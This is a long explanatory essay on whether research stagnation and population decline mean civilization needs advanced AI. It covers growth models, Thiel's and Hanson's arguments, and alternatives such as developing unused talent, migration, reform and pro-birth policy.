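# Research Stagnation and Population Decline as Arguments That Civilization Needs AI

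## How ideas, people and economic growth are connected

Economic growth is a rise in what an economy produces. Growth in income per person is the usual measure of how living standards change, and in the United States it has been about 2% a year for 150 years. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a San Francisco Fed public lecture, the Stanford economist Charles Jones attributed that growth to people finding new ideas, which raise incomes. If he is right, growth depends on how many people look for new ideas, and in much of the world women now have too few children for that number to keep rising forever.

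Some people conclude that civilization needs advanced AI, meaning AI that, unlike today's, could do most of the work of skilled people, including research. Their argument has four premises, and critics dispute different parts of it.

1. Living standards rise, over the long run, because people find new ideas. Hardly anyone in the debate disputes this.
2. Each new idea takes more effort than the last. The dispute is over measurement: whether research productivity, the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers, is really falling.
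3. The supply of researchers will stop growing and then shrink, because the population will. Forecasters disagree about how far population will fall, and economists about whether growth would fall with it. Earlier forecasts of depopulation and stagnation also have a track record, which bears on how far to trust the new ones.
4. Only advanced AI can replace the missing researchers. Some critics hold that other remedies would do, such as bringing into research the many talented people who never get the chance. Others doubt that AI can take over the work.
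5. So delay, a temporary halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI, risks the end of progress. Someone could grant all four premises and still resist this. Populations change over generations, while a delay might last a few years, and an economy that has stopped growing might be a perfectly good one to live in.

### Total factor productivity

Economists can count workers and price machines, but ideas have no natural unit. Robert Solow found a way around this in the 1950s, which Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, explains in an essay headed *Draft for comment*. In the basic model, output depends on capital (machines, buildings) and labor. A second identical factory with a second identical workforce should double output. Doubling the machines alone should not, because the same workers cannot run them all, and eventually the extra output only pays for the upkeep of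 the extra machines. An economy therefore cannot keep raising output per worker just by adding capital. Solow added a multiplier, A, on capital and labor together, now called total factor productivity (TFP). It accounts for the output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain.

Nobody observes A directly, so Solow took the growth of output per worker and subtracted the growth of capital per worker multiplied by capital's share of income. The remainder is TFP growth. If output per worker grows at 2% a year, capital per worker grows at 1.5% and capital earns a third of income, TFP growth is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5%. Solow found that in the United States between 1909 and 1949, output per worker more than doubled while capital per worker rose by only about 30%. He attributed 87.5% of the gain in output per worker to technology.

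TFP is the usual proxy for technology, but a rough one, because it is a residual and can also reflect other things. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that TFP fell for two decades in countries like Italy and Spain. Their stock of ideas clearly had not shrunk, so he infers that labor and capital were going to the wrong uses. A slump in TFP is therefore not by itself proof of a shortage of ideas.

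### Why ideas make the number of people matter

Solow did not try to explain what made his multiplier grow. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, offered an explanation that later won him a Nobel Prize. It starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that everyone can use an idea at once without using it up. This is not true of tools or skills. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, while a second copy of a design costs almost nothing.

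Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. It can double production by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, using the same design. If it had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, it would make twice as many drives, each holding 50% more. Doubling every input would therefore triple its total storage output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

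The same property links living standards to population size. Jones observes that a country needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but somebody has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the *total* stock of ideas. A larger population leaves less land or oil for each person, but it also has more people to discover ideas, which everyone can then use. So the level of income per person depends on the number of people looking for ideas, and its growth depends on the growth of that number.

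Because ideas cross borders, the relevant population is that of all the countries that produce them, and we should not expect a single country's growth, such as Luxembourg's, to track its own birth rate. Even a billion people add little to the search for ideas if they have no access to schooling, and Romer argued that the right measure of scale is human capital, the stock of education and training, rather than population.

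### The idea production function

Growth theorists compress all this into one equation for the speed at which technology advances:

growth of A = αN^λ A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology already reached, and "growth of A" is its percentage increase per year.
- N is the number of people seeking ideas.
- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the overall speed of discovery.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1 there is none, and twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. At λ = 3/4, some of them chase the same discoveries, and doubling their number raises growth by only about 68%.
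- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 they get no harder. At β = 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that the same researchers can produce to an eighth.

An "idea" in this equation is a *percentage* improvement, so "harder to find" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Crawford's *Draft for comment* compares research to a sales team. Five people each close $1 million of sales a year and the company doubles in size; the next year ten people each close $1 million and it doubles again. Any sales manager would call their productivity unchanged, but it has halved if productivity is defined as the company's growth rate divided by the size of the team. Research productivity is measured the same way, so it can fall without researchers getting any worse at their jobs. If β is between 0 and 1, a researcher's absolute contribution even rises as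 technology advances, but too slowly to keep the percentage constant. Absolute gains get harder only if β is above 1.

Now suppose that the number of researchers grows at a rate n, and ask what steady growth rate of technology, g, it can sustain.

1. For g to stay constant, αN^λ A^(−β) must stay constant, and so must the ratio N^λ/A^β.
2. The top of that ratio grows at λn and the bottom at βg, so it stays constant only if λn = βg.
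3. Therefore g = λn/β.

In the short run, n can exceed population growth because a society can move a larger share of its people into research. That share cannot pass 100%, so in the long run n equals the population growth rate. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) takes λ = 1 and β = 3 as one reasonable reading of the evidence. Population growth of 1% a year then sustains technology growth of about 0.33% a year. Technology doubles each time the number of researchers rises eightfold, which takes about two centuries at 1% a year.

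A third of a percent is far below the 2% a year that the United States has averaged since the 1950s. Jones attributes about 0.5 percentage points of that 2% to longer schooling and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work. He attributes another 0.3 to better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, 0.7 to a rising share of people doing research, and the last 0.3 to population growth. Every source except population growth has a limit. People can't keep adding years of schooling indefinitely, for example. On this view, most US growth has come from one-time gains, and growth will drop once they run out, even if the population keeps growing.

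Jones rightly calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise. He assumes the one-third ratio between researcher growth and technology growth instead of estimating it, and he uses a provisional figure for talent. The 0.3 for population is therefore only as reliable as that ratio. The exercise also doesn't establish when growth will slow, since Jones allows that the other trends could continue for another 50 or even 100 years.

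In the equation, N can include machines as well as people searching for ideas. If machines could do researchers' work, N could grow without population growth, and the long-run limit of λn/β, where n is the population growth rate, would no longer apply.

### Models in which a constant population is enough

Romer's original equation is the special case with β = 0 and λ = 1, where N stands for the human capital at work in research. A fixed research force then produces a fixed growth rate forever. Economists call such models fully endogenous because the long-run growth rate depends on choices made inside the economy, such as how much research to do. Models with β above zero are semi-endogenous. In these models, a subsidy that puts more people into research speeds up growth for a while and leaves income permanently higher, but the growth rate drifts back to λn/β.

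Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth followed from his choice of equation, writing that it "is more like an assumption than a result of the model." He chose that equation partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

In Romer's equation, a fixed number of researchers gives steady growth, so a rising number should give accelerating growth. Jones (1995) showed that growth rates had stayed flat while the number of scientists and engineers in research rose exponentially. *Draft for comment* cites National Science Foundation counts of fewer than 200,000 of them in the United States in 1950 and nearly a million in 1987. According to Romer's equation, that increase should have raised the growth rate roughly fivefold.

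The effect of β is easiest to see when the population and the number of researchers are constant. Suppose technology grows at 1% a year today. If β = 0, it keeps growing at 1% a year and after a century is about 170% above its present level. If β = 3, growth slows to 0.25% a year by the end of the century, and technology is only about 59% above its present level. It continues to improve after that, but its growth rate keeps falling towards zero.

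In the late 1990s several economists, including Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, tried to explain how steady growth could continue without population growth. In their models a bigger population produces a wider range of products, and researchers spread out across them. The number of researchers per product stays the same, so productivity in each product line grows at a constant rate regardless of population size. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objected that this depends on two exact coincidences. Research within each product line must not get any harder, and the number of products must rise in strict proportion to population. If products multiply more slowly than people, the accelerating growth returns, and if they multiply faster, long-run growth depends on population growth again. Jones built the leading semi-endogenous model himself, so he is hardly a neutral judge. But he conceded in the same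 paper that theory alone could not show which family of models describes the world, and that someone would have to estimate the parameters.

### Fertility and replacement

Leaving migration aside, whether n is positive or negative depends on births and deaths. The standard measure of births is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College explains that the 2025 rate for the United States is the sum of the average number of children born that year to women at each age from 15 to 44. The rate describes a hypothetical woman, so it dips if many women put off having children for a few years, even if they all have just as many in the end.

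Replacement fertility is the rate that keeps a population constant without migration. The United Nations' *The end of high fertility* (2017) puts it at about 2.1 births per woman. It exceeds two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so it takes 2.05 births to produce one daughter, and because some daughters die before they can have children. Replacement fertility is above 2.1 where child mortality is high or parents have unusually many sons.

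Small differences around this number compound. At a total fertility rate of 1.4, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, a decline of roughly 1.3% a year if generations are 30 years apart. A population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because large generations already born go on to have children. Births per woman have been falling for several decades in both rich and poor countries, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Declining Fertility Rates across the World* (2026). Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a new paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that puts the peak of world population at 2056, three decades earlier than the UN expects.

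### Slowdown, stagnation and decline

People who warn about the end of growth can mean different things. A slowdown is a lower but still positive rate of growth in income per person, such as a fall from 2% a year to 0.3%. Stagnation is growth that falls close to zero and stays there. In semi-endogenous models, weaker population growth leads to a slowdown, and a constant population leads gradually to stagnation. If population shrinks steadily, both families of models lead to what Jones calls the Empty Planet result, in which income per person does not fall but levels off, possibly well above where it is today.

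The idea production function cannot generate decline, meaning a lasting fall in income per person. Nothing on its right-hand side can be negative, so technology can stall but never go backwards. Total output can still fall by about 0.7% a year if income per person grows at 0.3% while the population shrinks by 1%, though the average person is slightly better off. For technology to regress, people would have to lose knowledge. Jones mentions a possible case noted by the economist Michael Kremer, the island of Tasmania, whose stock of technology declined over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses were probably of limited importance for the world as a whole.

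## The case that civilization needs advanced AI

People who think civilization needs advanced AI worry about different things. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, believes that progress outside computing slowed half a century ago and that a society without growth breaks down. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects innovation to stop for centuries once the world's population, and with it the world economy, starts to shrink. Some technology executives and governments worry about a more immediate problem, a shortage of workers to look after the old and pay for their pensions.

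These arguments often appear together, but each would require AI to do something different. Ending Thiel's stagnation would require AI to make discoveries, or help people make them, in fields like energy and medicine. Preventing Hanson's pause would require AI to replace people throughout the economy, because Hanson ties innovation to the economy's total size. An aging society needs machines that can fill existing jobs and income that its government can tax. Evidence that AI can do one of these things is only weak evidence that it can do the others, since a program that designs drugs, for example, can't help a patient out of bed.

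### Thiel on technological stagnation

Thiel set out his thesis in "The End of the Future," which National Review published on October 3, 2011, according to The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?*. Technological progress is hard to measure, so he inferred it from incomes. He reasoned that real progress should make people more prosperous, so if incomes have hardly risen, progress has probably been slow. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* includes his caveat that other factors can offset the gains from technology. For example, incomes can stall when labor and capital go to the wrong uses, as Jones inferred for Italy and Spain.

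Thiel therefore adds a physical measure, the speed of travel. Ships, then railroads, then cars and airplanes carried people ever faster for four centuries, until airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003. In 2026 he told The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, that in 1967 the word "technology" covered rockets, new medicines and the Green Revolution in agriculture as well as computers, while today it usually means only computers.

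Thiel also looks at which industries make people rich. Dan Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* records Thiel's count of the 92 people worth at least $10 billion in 2012. Eleven had made their money in technology, all of them in computers, and 25 in natural resources. Thiel treats the resource fortunes as signs of technological failure, because people pay far more for fuel or food when there isn't enough of it. But a list of billionaires shows who kept the profits from an invention or a shortage, so it would miss progress that mostly benefited customers.

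Thiel says universities now produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, the decade of quantum mechanics and penicillin. He doubts that progress is as fast now as it was then, but he argues that even if it is, the average scientist must be 99% less productive. This is a cruder version of the research productivity measure, since it counts degrees rather than researchers and assumes equal progress in the two periods.

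Thiel considers two explanations for the slowdown. One is that scientists may have made the easy discoveries first. He prefers a cultural explanation, that the atomic bomb taught people to fear science and research became bureaucratic, regulated and averse to risk over the following decades. His main example is nuclear power. He blames its decline on India's 1974 bomb rather than on accidents such as Three Mile Island, which most people blame. India built the bomb after receiving reactor technology from Canada and the United States, and Thiel thinks this led regulators to block new reactor designs to stop the spread of weapons.

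In *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, an article in The Nation, Heer (2025) finds Thiel's cultural explanation for the stagnation absurd. Thiel says that "the hippies did win" around 1969, but Heer points out that Richard Nixon, Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher won the elections. Reagan and Thatcher then cut taxes and regulation, and by Thiel's own account the stagnation continued. Heer does not dismiss the slowdown itself, noting that left-wing historians such as Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner also described a long downturn beginning in the 1970s.

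#### Why a society without growth might come apart

Thiel's fear of stagnation owes much to the French philosopher René Girard, who taught that people want things because other people want them. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that explains Thiel's views, argues that if conflict comes from rivalry over the same goods, more goods might end it but more schooling won't. Without growth, people can get ahead only by taking from each other, and Thiel expects their politics to become more autocratic.

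Thiel also gives more ordinary reasons. Governments that run deficits, students who borrow and universities that train ever more PhDs count on future growth. Inheritance causes little resentment when most wealth has yet to be created, but in a stagnant economy it may decide who does well. He observes that US inequality rose only slightly between 1945 and 1968 and much more during the decades of slow progress, although the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* (1972) had led people to expect that life could improve in other ways as growth slowed.

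Thiel calls this a correlation, and it comes from one country with much else going on. His interviewer at The Harvard Salient raised the economist Joseph Schumpeter's opposite theory, that innovation breeds hostility to capitalism because it displaces established interests. Thiel replied that technology doesn't solve everything, but that many problems get worse in a zero-sum society. That may be true, but it doesn't show that slow growth leads to collapse.

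#### AI as the exception

In 2011 Thiel called computers "the single great hope for the technological future." By June 2025 he had narrowed that hope to AI, telling the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that without it "there's just nothing going on."

But Thiel says of AI, in a passage that *EA as Antichrist* reproduces, "I'm not sure it's enough to really end the stagnation." He compares its likely effect to that of the internet in the late 1990s. He reasons that progress stalled even though the world has had plenty of smart people. If science lacks people willing to try strange ideas, a conventionally smart machine may not make up for that. He also expects governments to regulate AI heavily, as they have other technologies.

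Thiel's doubts follow from his preferred explanation for the slowdown, which is that regulators and conformity hold back progress. Applying more intelligence to research should help if the easy discoveries are gone. But to the extent that Thiel is right, AI can do less on its own, because a better reactor designed by AI would still need approval.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson's argument does not depend on whether progress has already slowed. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he starts from the observation that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially, apart from a few rare jumps to faster growth. Growth should slow down because people try the easiest and most valuable innovations first, but it should also speed up because a richer world with better technology can search more effectively. Since growth has done neither, he infers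 that the two effects roughly cancel out. He also infers that the number of innovations found each year is proportional to the size of the world economy, with each one improving some industry by a typical percentage.

If the population fell and the economy shrank to half its peak, then by the same rule people would find at most half as many innovations a year. Hanson expects further damage from lost economies of scale. Growing firms pay large fixed costs, such as an automated factory, to make each additional unit cheaper. Shrinking firms would have fewer units to spread those costs over, so they would start to undo such investments. They would also keep patching old, complicated systems that a growing firm would have replaced. However, a smaller population would inherit more capital per person and suffer less congestion.

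#### Less innovation or none?

Hanson concluded that innovation "grinds to a halt." A reader objected that half as many innovations would still be some, and that as long as there are people, they will keep having ideas.

In a later note to the post, Hanson answered by comparing new innovation with everything people have already discovered. He assumed that the total stock of innovation is proportional to all economic activity to date. The latest period is always a sizable share of that total in a growing economy, but its share falls towards zero in a shrinking one.

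Suppose an economy's annual activity always doubles every 23.9 years up to its peak and halves every 60 years after it. At the peak, one year of activity adds 2.9% to the running total. After 120 years of decline, annual activity, and with it the number of new innovations, has fallen by three quarters. The total has nearly tripled over the same period, so the growth rate has fallen by more than nine tenths, to 0.25%.

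The reader is right that innovation never reaches zero in any given year, but Hanson is also right that its percentage contribution fades and that the total approaches a ceiling, which in this example is about 3.5 times the stock at the peak. He finds the same leveling-off of income per person when he works through Jones's model of a falling population. "Halt" therefore fairly describes the very long run, but it is misleading for the first century of decline, when the stock of innovation would still almost triple.

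#### How much innovation is left

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates how much people will discover before progress fades out, measured in years of innovation at the pace of a steadily growing world.

1. The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. He assumes that it keeps doing so for another 30 years, until population peaks. That gives 30 years of innovation.
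2. After the peak the economy shrinks forever, and he takes the fall in population as a stand-in for the fall in output. With 30-year generations, a fertility rate of 1.48 halves the population every 60 years.
3. An economy that keeps halving produces a finite total, even over an infinite future. If D is the old doubling time and H the halving time, that total is proportional to H. An economy of the same starting size that kept growing for T years would produce a total proportional to D × (2^(T/D) − 1).
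4. Setting the two totals equal gives T = D × log₂(1 + H/D). This is how many years of ordinary growth would yield as much innovation as the whole of the decline.
5. With D = 23.9 and H = 60, T is 43.3 years. Adding the first 30 gives 73.3 years of innovation, or as much as a steadily growing world would have achieved by about 2097.

The result changes with the speed of the decline:

| Halving time of the economy | Innovation during the decline | Total innovation left |
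|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28.0 years' worth | 58.0 years' worth |
| 60 years | 43.3 years' worth | 73.3 years' worth |
| 120 years | 61.9 years' worth | 91.9 years' worth |

Hanson estimates that everything discovered during the decline, however many centuries it lasts, would amount to about 43 years of progress at the old pace. He is not predicting that innovation stops in 2097.

He mistakenly matches the 120-year halving time to a fertility rate of 1.68. With replacement at 2.1, the matching rate is about 1.77. At 1.68 the population would halve roughly every 93 years, leaving about 85 years' worth of innovation instead of 92. This hardly affects his conclusion that less than a century's worth remains. He also thinks his totals are slightly too high, because a real economy would slow gradually before it started to shrink.

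The date of the peak matters more, since each year's delay adds a full year of innovation. Hanson's figure of 30 years puts the peak close to 2056, the year Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project. Most of all, the estimate depends on innovation staying proportional to the size of the economy. Another reader doubted this, arguing that innovation had historically allowed populations to grow and that better institutions might produce more of it even with a tenth of today's population. Hanson thinks firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation, without much success. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out success once the incentive is stronger.

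#### What AI would have to do

Hanson writes that the pause can be avoided if people build cheap enough human-level AI before the decline gets too deep. Machines could then replace the missing people, and the economy and innovation would keep growing. His rule ties innovation to activity in the whole economy, so an AI that only did research might not be enough.

He was not optimistic about meeting this deadline. Around 2023, judging by the date in his estimate, he thought that reaching human-level AI in time would be "quite a challenge." In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he calls AI before the pause an "off chance." His default forecast is several centuries of decline, ending when small, closed communities with many children, such as the Amish, have grown large enough to replace the societies around them.

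The remedy that interests Hanson most there is higher fertility. He thinks large payments to parents would work and that governments could finance them with debt, but he doubts that elites would accept the effects on things they value, such as gender equality and long schooling. His argument is therefore a reason to want advanced AI, though he would also be satisfied with more children and expected to get neither.

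### Workers and public finances

Aging causes problems well before a population starts to shrink. Suppose 60% of a country's people work today and 50% will in 30 years. Each worker must then produce 20% more to keep income per person constant, which requires productivity growth of about 0.6% a year. This growth requires no new discoveries if firms and hospitals can get the extra output from existing technology.

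Alex Schultz, Meta's data chief, made the argument at the Financial Times' Future of AI Summit on November 4, 2026. Stenlund (2026), in *Meta-chef*, a report for the Swedish business site Realtid, describes him as saying that the world is not thinking hard enough about population collapse and desperately needs more productivity, partly so that a smaller workforce can care for more old people. Schultz also said that the world would have far fewer people in 50 years, which doesn't fit the article's own forecast that world population may peak as early as 2064. A peak that year would leave about twelve years of decline, which would be unlikely to undo almost four decades of growth. His case is stronger if it rests on the working-age population, which is expected to shrink sooner and faster than the total.

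His evidence about AI was mixed. AI agents handle more than 10% of certain tasks in Meta's data warehouse without human involvement, but less than half of his team uses AI tools effectively. Managing data is also very different from nursing. His enthusiasm deserves less weight than his examples because Meta is spending heavily on AI and gains if others do too.

Japan's government makes a similar argument for a country with an older population. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) lists population decline first among the longstanding problems that AI can help solve, ahead of weak investment and stagnant wages. Local governments have to keep services running with fewer resources while roads and pipes grow more expensive to maintain. The plan promotes AI in medical and long-term care and "physical AI," which acts through machines and equipment. It also covers a government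 AI service for 180,000 public employees.

Japan's government argues that the country can expect especially large benefits because its labor shortages are so serious. But in the same plan it concedes that, despite this need, the gap between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025.

Paying for old age is another problem. In its economic policy guidelines, the Government of Japan (2025) called for innovation and higher productivity to keep "the economic pie from shrinking" as the population declines, alongside reforms to make public finances and social security sustainable. Growth helps public finances only if governments can tax the added income. Where payroll taxes fund pensions, an AI that raises profits while replacing workers could increase output and still leave the pension system short of money. Higher wages would bring in more revenue,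 but they would also raise costs where pensions rise with wages.

In *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) recommends both investing in technology and adapting institutions to longer lives. Under his recommendation, as under Japan's plan, much of the benefit could come from AI that is less capable than advanced AI. Of the three arguments, the one about workers and pensions depends least on AI that can do research.

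### Who argues against slowing AI

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, worries about both stagnation and a shortage of workers. In the podcast interview *Marc Andreessen* (2026), he said that after 50 years of slow technological change and with population growth declining, AI and robots are arriving "precisely when we actually need them." He expects the remaining human workers to be more valuable as a result. According to UX Tigers, he now accepts more of Thiel's claim that progress came in software ("bits") rather than the physical world ("atoms"). The blogger Scott Alexander has forecast a "short and grim" future without AI.

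*Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) describes regulation, policy choices and limited infrastructure as some of the biggest barriers to progress. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, which gives him a stake in removing those barriers.

Thiel goes furthest, arguing that AI has dangers but that a society with zero growth is more dangerous. He and Sam Wolfe gave the argument a religious form in an essay for the Catholic-leaning journal First Things, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*. In the essay, the Antichrist is a well-meaning administrator who gains worldwide power by promising safety. Climate activists and AI safety researchers unwittingly help by calling for treaties, common regulations and coordinated AI moratoriums.

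*EA as Antichrist* offers a secular version. Governments have often become totalitarian by promising protection from an exaggerated threat. If the threat from AI is exaggerated too, restricting AI risks totalitarianism and gives up the most promising source of growth.

Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate his investments, and that calling regulators servants of the Antichrist makes it impossible to discuss whether a particular rule is any good. Thiel's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his own estimate of AI's power is a harder problem for his argument. If AI matters about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s and may not end stagnation, we lose less by slowing it down than his warnings imply. That modest estimate also makes AI's dangers look smaller, which is part of why he opposes restrictions, but he has to apply the same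 estimate to its benefits.

Hanson is more restrained. He writes that deliberately slowing AI would make it harder to reach human-level AI before the pause, but he does not weigh this drawback there against any safety benefits the delay might have.

In Stenlund's account, Schultz wants more productivity from AI but does not argue against a pause. Japan's government wants the country to become the most "AI-friendly" in the world and lists "promoting innovation while mitigating risks" among its principles. In December 2025 it was planning to double the staff of a government-affiliated body that checks AI safety, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

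## The case that other remedies can sustain progress

Jones's models supply much of the case for AI, but he lists AI as only one of three forces that could keep growth from slowing, along with new researchers in China and India and better use of talent (Jones 2023, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*). Other economists and writers would add migration, reform, more births and longer careers.

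The world still has plenty of people who could become researchers. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand. His model gives a rough way to compare remedies that add researchers. In it, income per person is eventually proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, which he sets at 1/3. Doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise income per person by about 26%, because 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

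### Unused talent

Bell et al. (2017) tracked more than a million American inventors by linking patent, tax and school records. Children of the richest 1% of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children whose parents earned less than the median. Third-grade math scores explained very little of this gap. High scorers were much more likely than other children to become inventors, but only if they came from high-income families.

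Bell et al. call the people missing from invention "lost Einsteins" and think many of them never meet an inventor as children. Among people living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, tended to patent in that field. Better schools could hardly explain such narrow preferences. Girls who grew up near female inventors were more likely to become inventors, but growing up near male inventors made no difference to them.

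Bell et al. calculated that US innovation would quadruple if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. By Jones's rule, a fourfold rise in research worldwide would eventually raise income by 59%. Both figures assume complete equality, and Bell et al. did not test which programs would reduce the gaps. At the current pace, they calculated, women would need another 118 years to reach parity with men.

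Jaravel (2025), in *Innovation's Unseen Frontier*, notes that Finland has similar gaps even though education there is free through the doctorate, so abolishing tuition is not enough. He sees more promise in brief contact with women scientists, which led more high-achieving girls in a French study to enroll in selective science programs. That result is encouraging, but it does not show that more of these girls will become inventors.

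Women made up 3% of US inventors in 1976 and 14% in 2023. Brouillette (2025), in *The Lost Marie Curies and Foregone Economic Growth*, modeled three barriers: lower rewards for the same inventions, time lost to childcare, and lack of exposure to inventing while growing up. If women earned much less for the same work, only the most talented would choose research and they would clearly outperform men, but they outperform men only slightly. Mothers in research also work only about 5% fewer hours than women without children. Brouillette therefore attributes most of the gender gap to exposure, though he infers this from what the other two barriers leave unexplained. He estimates that removing all three would raise US income per person by 14.2% in the long run, but estimates of what women could add differ greatly.

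Jaravel's model, built with Elias Einiö and Josh Feng, implies that gender parity would raise productivity growth in rich countries from 2.0% to 3.4% a year. After a century, productivity would be almost four times what it would otherwise have been. Brouillette explains that his estimate is smaller because ideas get harder to find in his model. More inventors then have a *level effect*, in which income moves to a permanently higher path but growth returns to its old rate. Jaravel and his colleagues find a *growth effect*, in which growth stays faster forever. Their model also includes women's tendency to invent different products from men, which Brouillette leaves out. Still, the number of researchers has risen several times over without speeding up growth, so a level effect is easier to believe.

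The largest reserve of talent is outside the rich countries. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. Between 2013 and 2016, Tsinghua University in Beijing produced more of the most highly cited papers in science, technology and mathematics than any other university. Jones can imagine the number of researchers worldwide growing by a factor of three or even seven as poorer countries develop, which would eventually raise income by 44% or 91%. If half of that gain came within a century, it would raise annual growth by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

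In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule studied people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Those from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented competitors from rich countries. According to UPEN, a network of British universities, the two economists estimate that bringing such people fully into science could raise the world's output of knowledge by 10% or more. *The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere*, an essay on the Progress Forum, extends the idea of lost talent to the billions of people in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It argues that economic growth there matters for progress everywhere, though each country can make the transition from poor to rich only once.

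### Migration to research centers

Talented people can also move to where research is already strong. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) followed 2,200 Olympiad medalists from more than a hundred countries. Among medalists with the same scores, they found that those who moved to the United States were four to six times as productive in mathematics as those who stayed at home, and those who moved to the United Kingdom were more than twice as productive.

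These ratios are probably too high. The researchers could not trace 45% of the medalists and assumed that they had stayed in their home countries. People who have left mathematics are presumably harder to find, so this assumption makes the people who stayed look less productive than they were. Medalists with equal scores at 18 may also have differed in ambition.

Many people cannot afford to move. In a survey of 610 former competitors, 66% of those from developing countries had wanted to study in the United States, but only 25% did. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that paying for the best foreign students to study there could raise the scientific output of future cohorts of talent by 42%. Jaravel cites the same figure as the gain from giving talented young people everywhere an equal chance, a much broader change than the one Agarwal and colleagues studied.

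In *The Global Race for Talent*, Prato (2025) used patent records to follow inventors who moved between the United States and the European Union. They filed 33% more patent applications a year after moving than similar inventors who stayed. Their former collaborators at home filed 16% more, which offset part of the home country's loss.

The effect on the whole economy is much smaller. In Prato's model, ending this migration would lower annual growth on both sides of the Atlantic by only about 0.07 percentage points. Doubling the flow of European inventors to the United States would raise long-run growth by 4% of its current rate, or roughly 0.05 percentage points. A student from a country with no research university probably gains more by moving than a French engineer does. Migration from poor countries may therefore matter more, but any migration only makes better use of people who already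 exist.

### Science funding and the rules that slow new ideas

Governments can also pay for more research. Jones cites an estimate, based on differences in US tax credits for research, that each extra dollar spent on research brings a social return of about 50 cents a year. He warns that many other studies of this question are unreliable. His rule implies that if more funding doubled the share of people doing research, income would eventually be 26% higher.

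Bell et al. doubt that income tax cuts for inventors would do much. The inventors with the greatest scientific impact earn more than $1 million a year on average, and would presumably do the same work for $950,000. But funding new research jobs could work even if tax cuts for existing inventors do not. How governments award money may also matter. A reader of Crawford's *Draft for comment* argued that grants reward previous results, which keeps scientists in established fields when they should be exploring new ones.

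Crawford himself suspects that institutions explain much of the recent slowdown. An invention raises TFP only once people use it widely, so delays between the laboratory and the market also lower measured progress. Another of his readers blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US environmental review law for making existing technology harder to use.

EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes a similar case. It cites evidence that ideas still help the firms that develop them, while other trends hold back growth across the economy. The trends it suggests include the slow spread of good methods from leading firms to the rest, and large companies' use of political connections to avoid competition. If EIG is right, millions of AI researchers could produce more ideas than the economy can absorb. EIG also mentions a finding that federal regulation alone cannot explain why American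 business has become less dynamic, so cutting rules might achieve less than reformers hope.

Neither Crawford nor EIG estimates how much growth reform would add. The gains from reform must also end eventually, once people and capital have moved to their best uses. But reform addresses Thiel's own explanation for stagnation more directly than AI does.

### Policies to raise births

In Jones's model, lasting growth is proportional to population growth, so more births could raise it permanently. But returning to replacement fertility would not be enough. For the population to grow by 1% a year, with generations 30 years apart, women would need to have about 2.8 children on average, and even that would sustain technology growth of only 0.33% a year.

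Governments have had little success in raising fertility even to the replacement rate. South Korea has spent heavily on encouraging births since the mid-2000s, yet its fertility rate fell from about 1.1 to 0.7 by 2023. Hungary offered parents large tax breaks and subsidized loans. Its rate rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, but fell to about 1.4 by 2024. Fertility might have been lower without these policies, and Hanson could reply that neither government paid enough.

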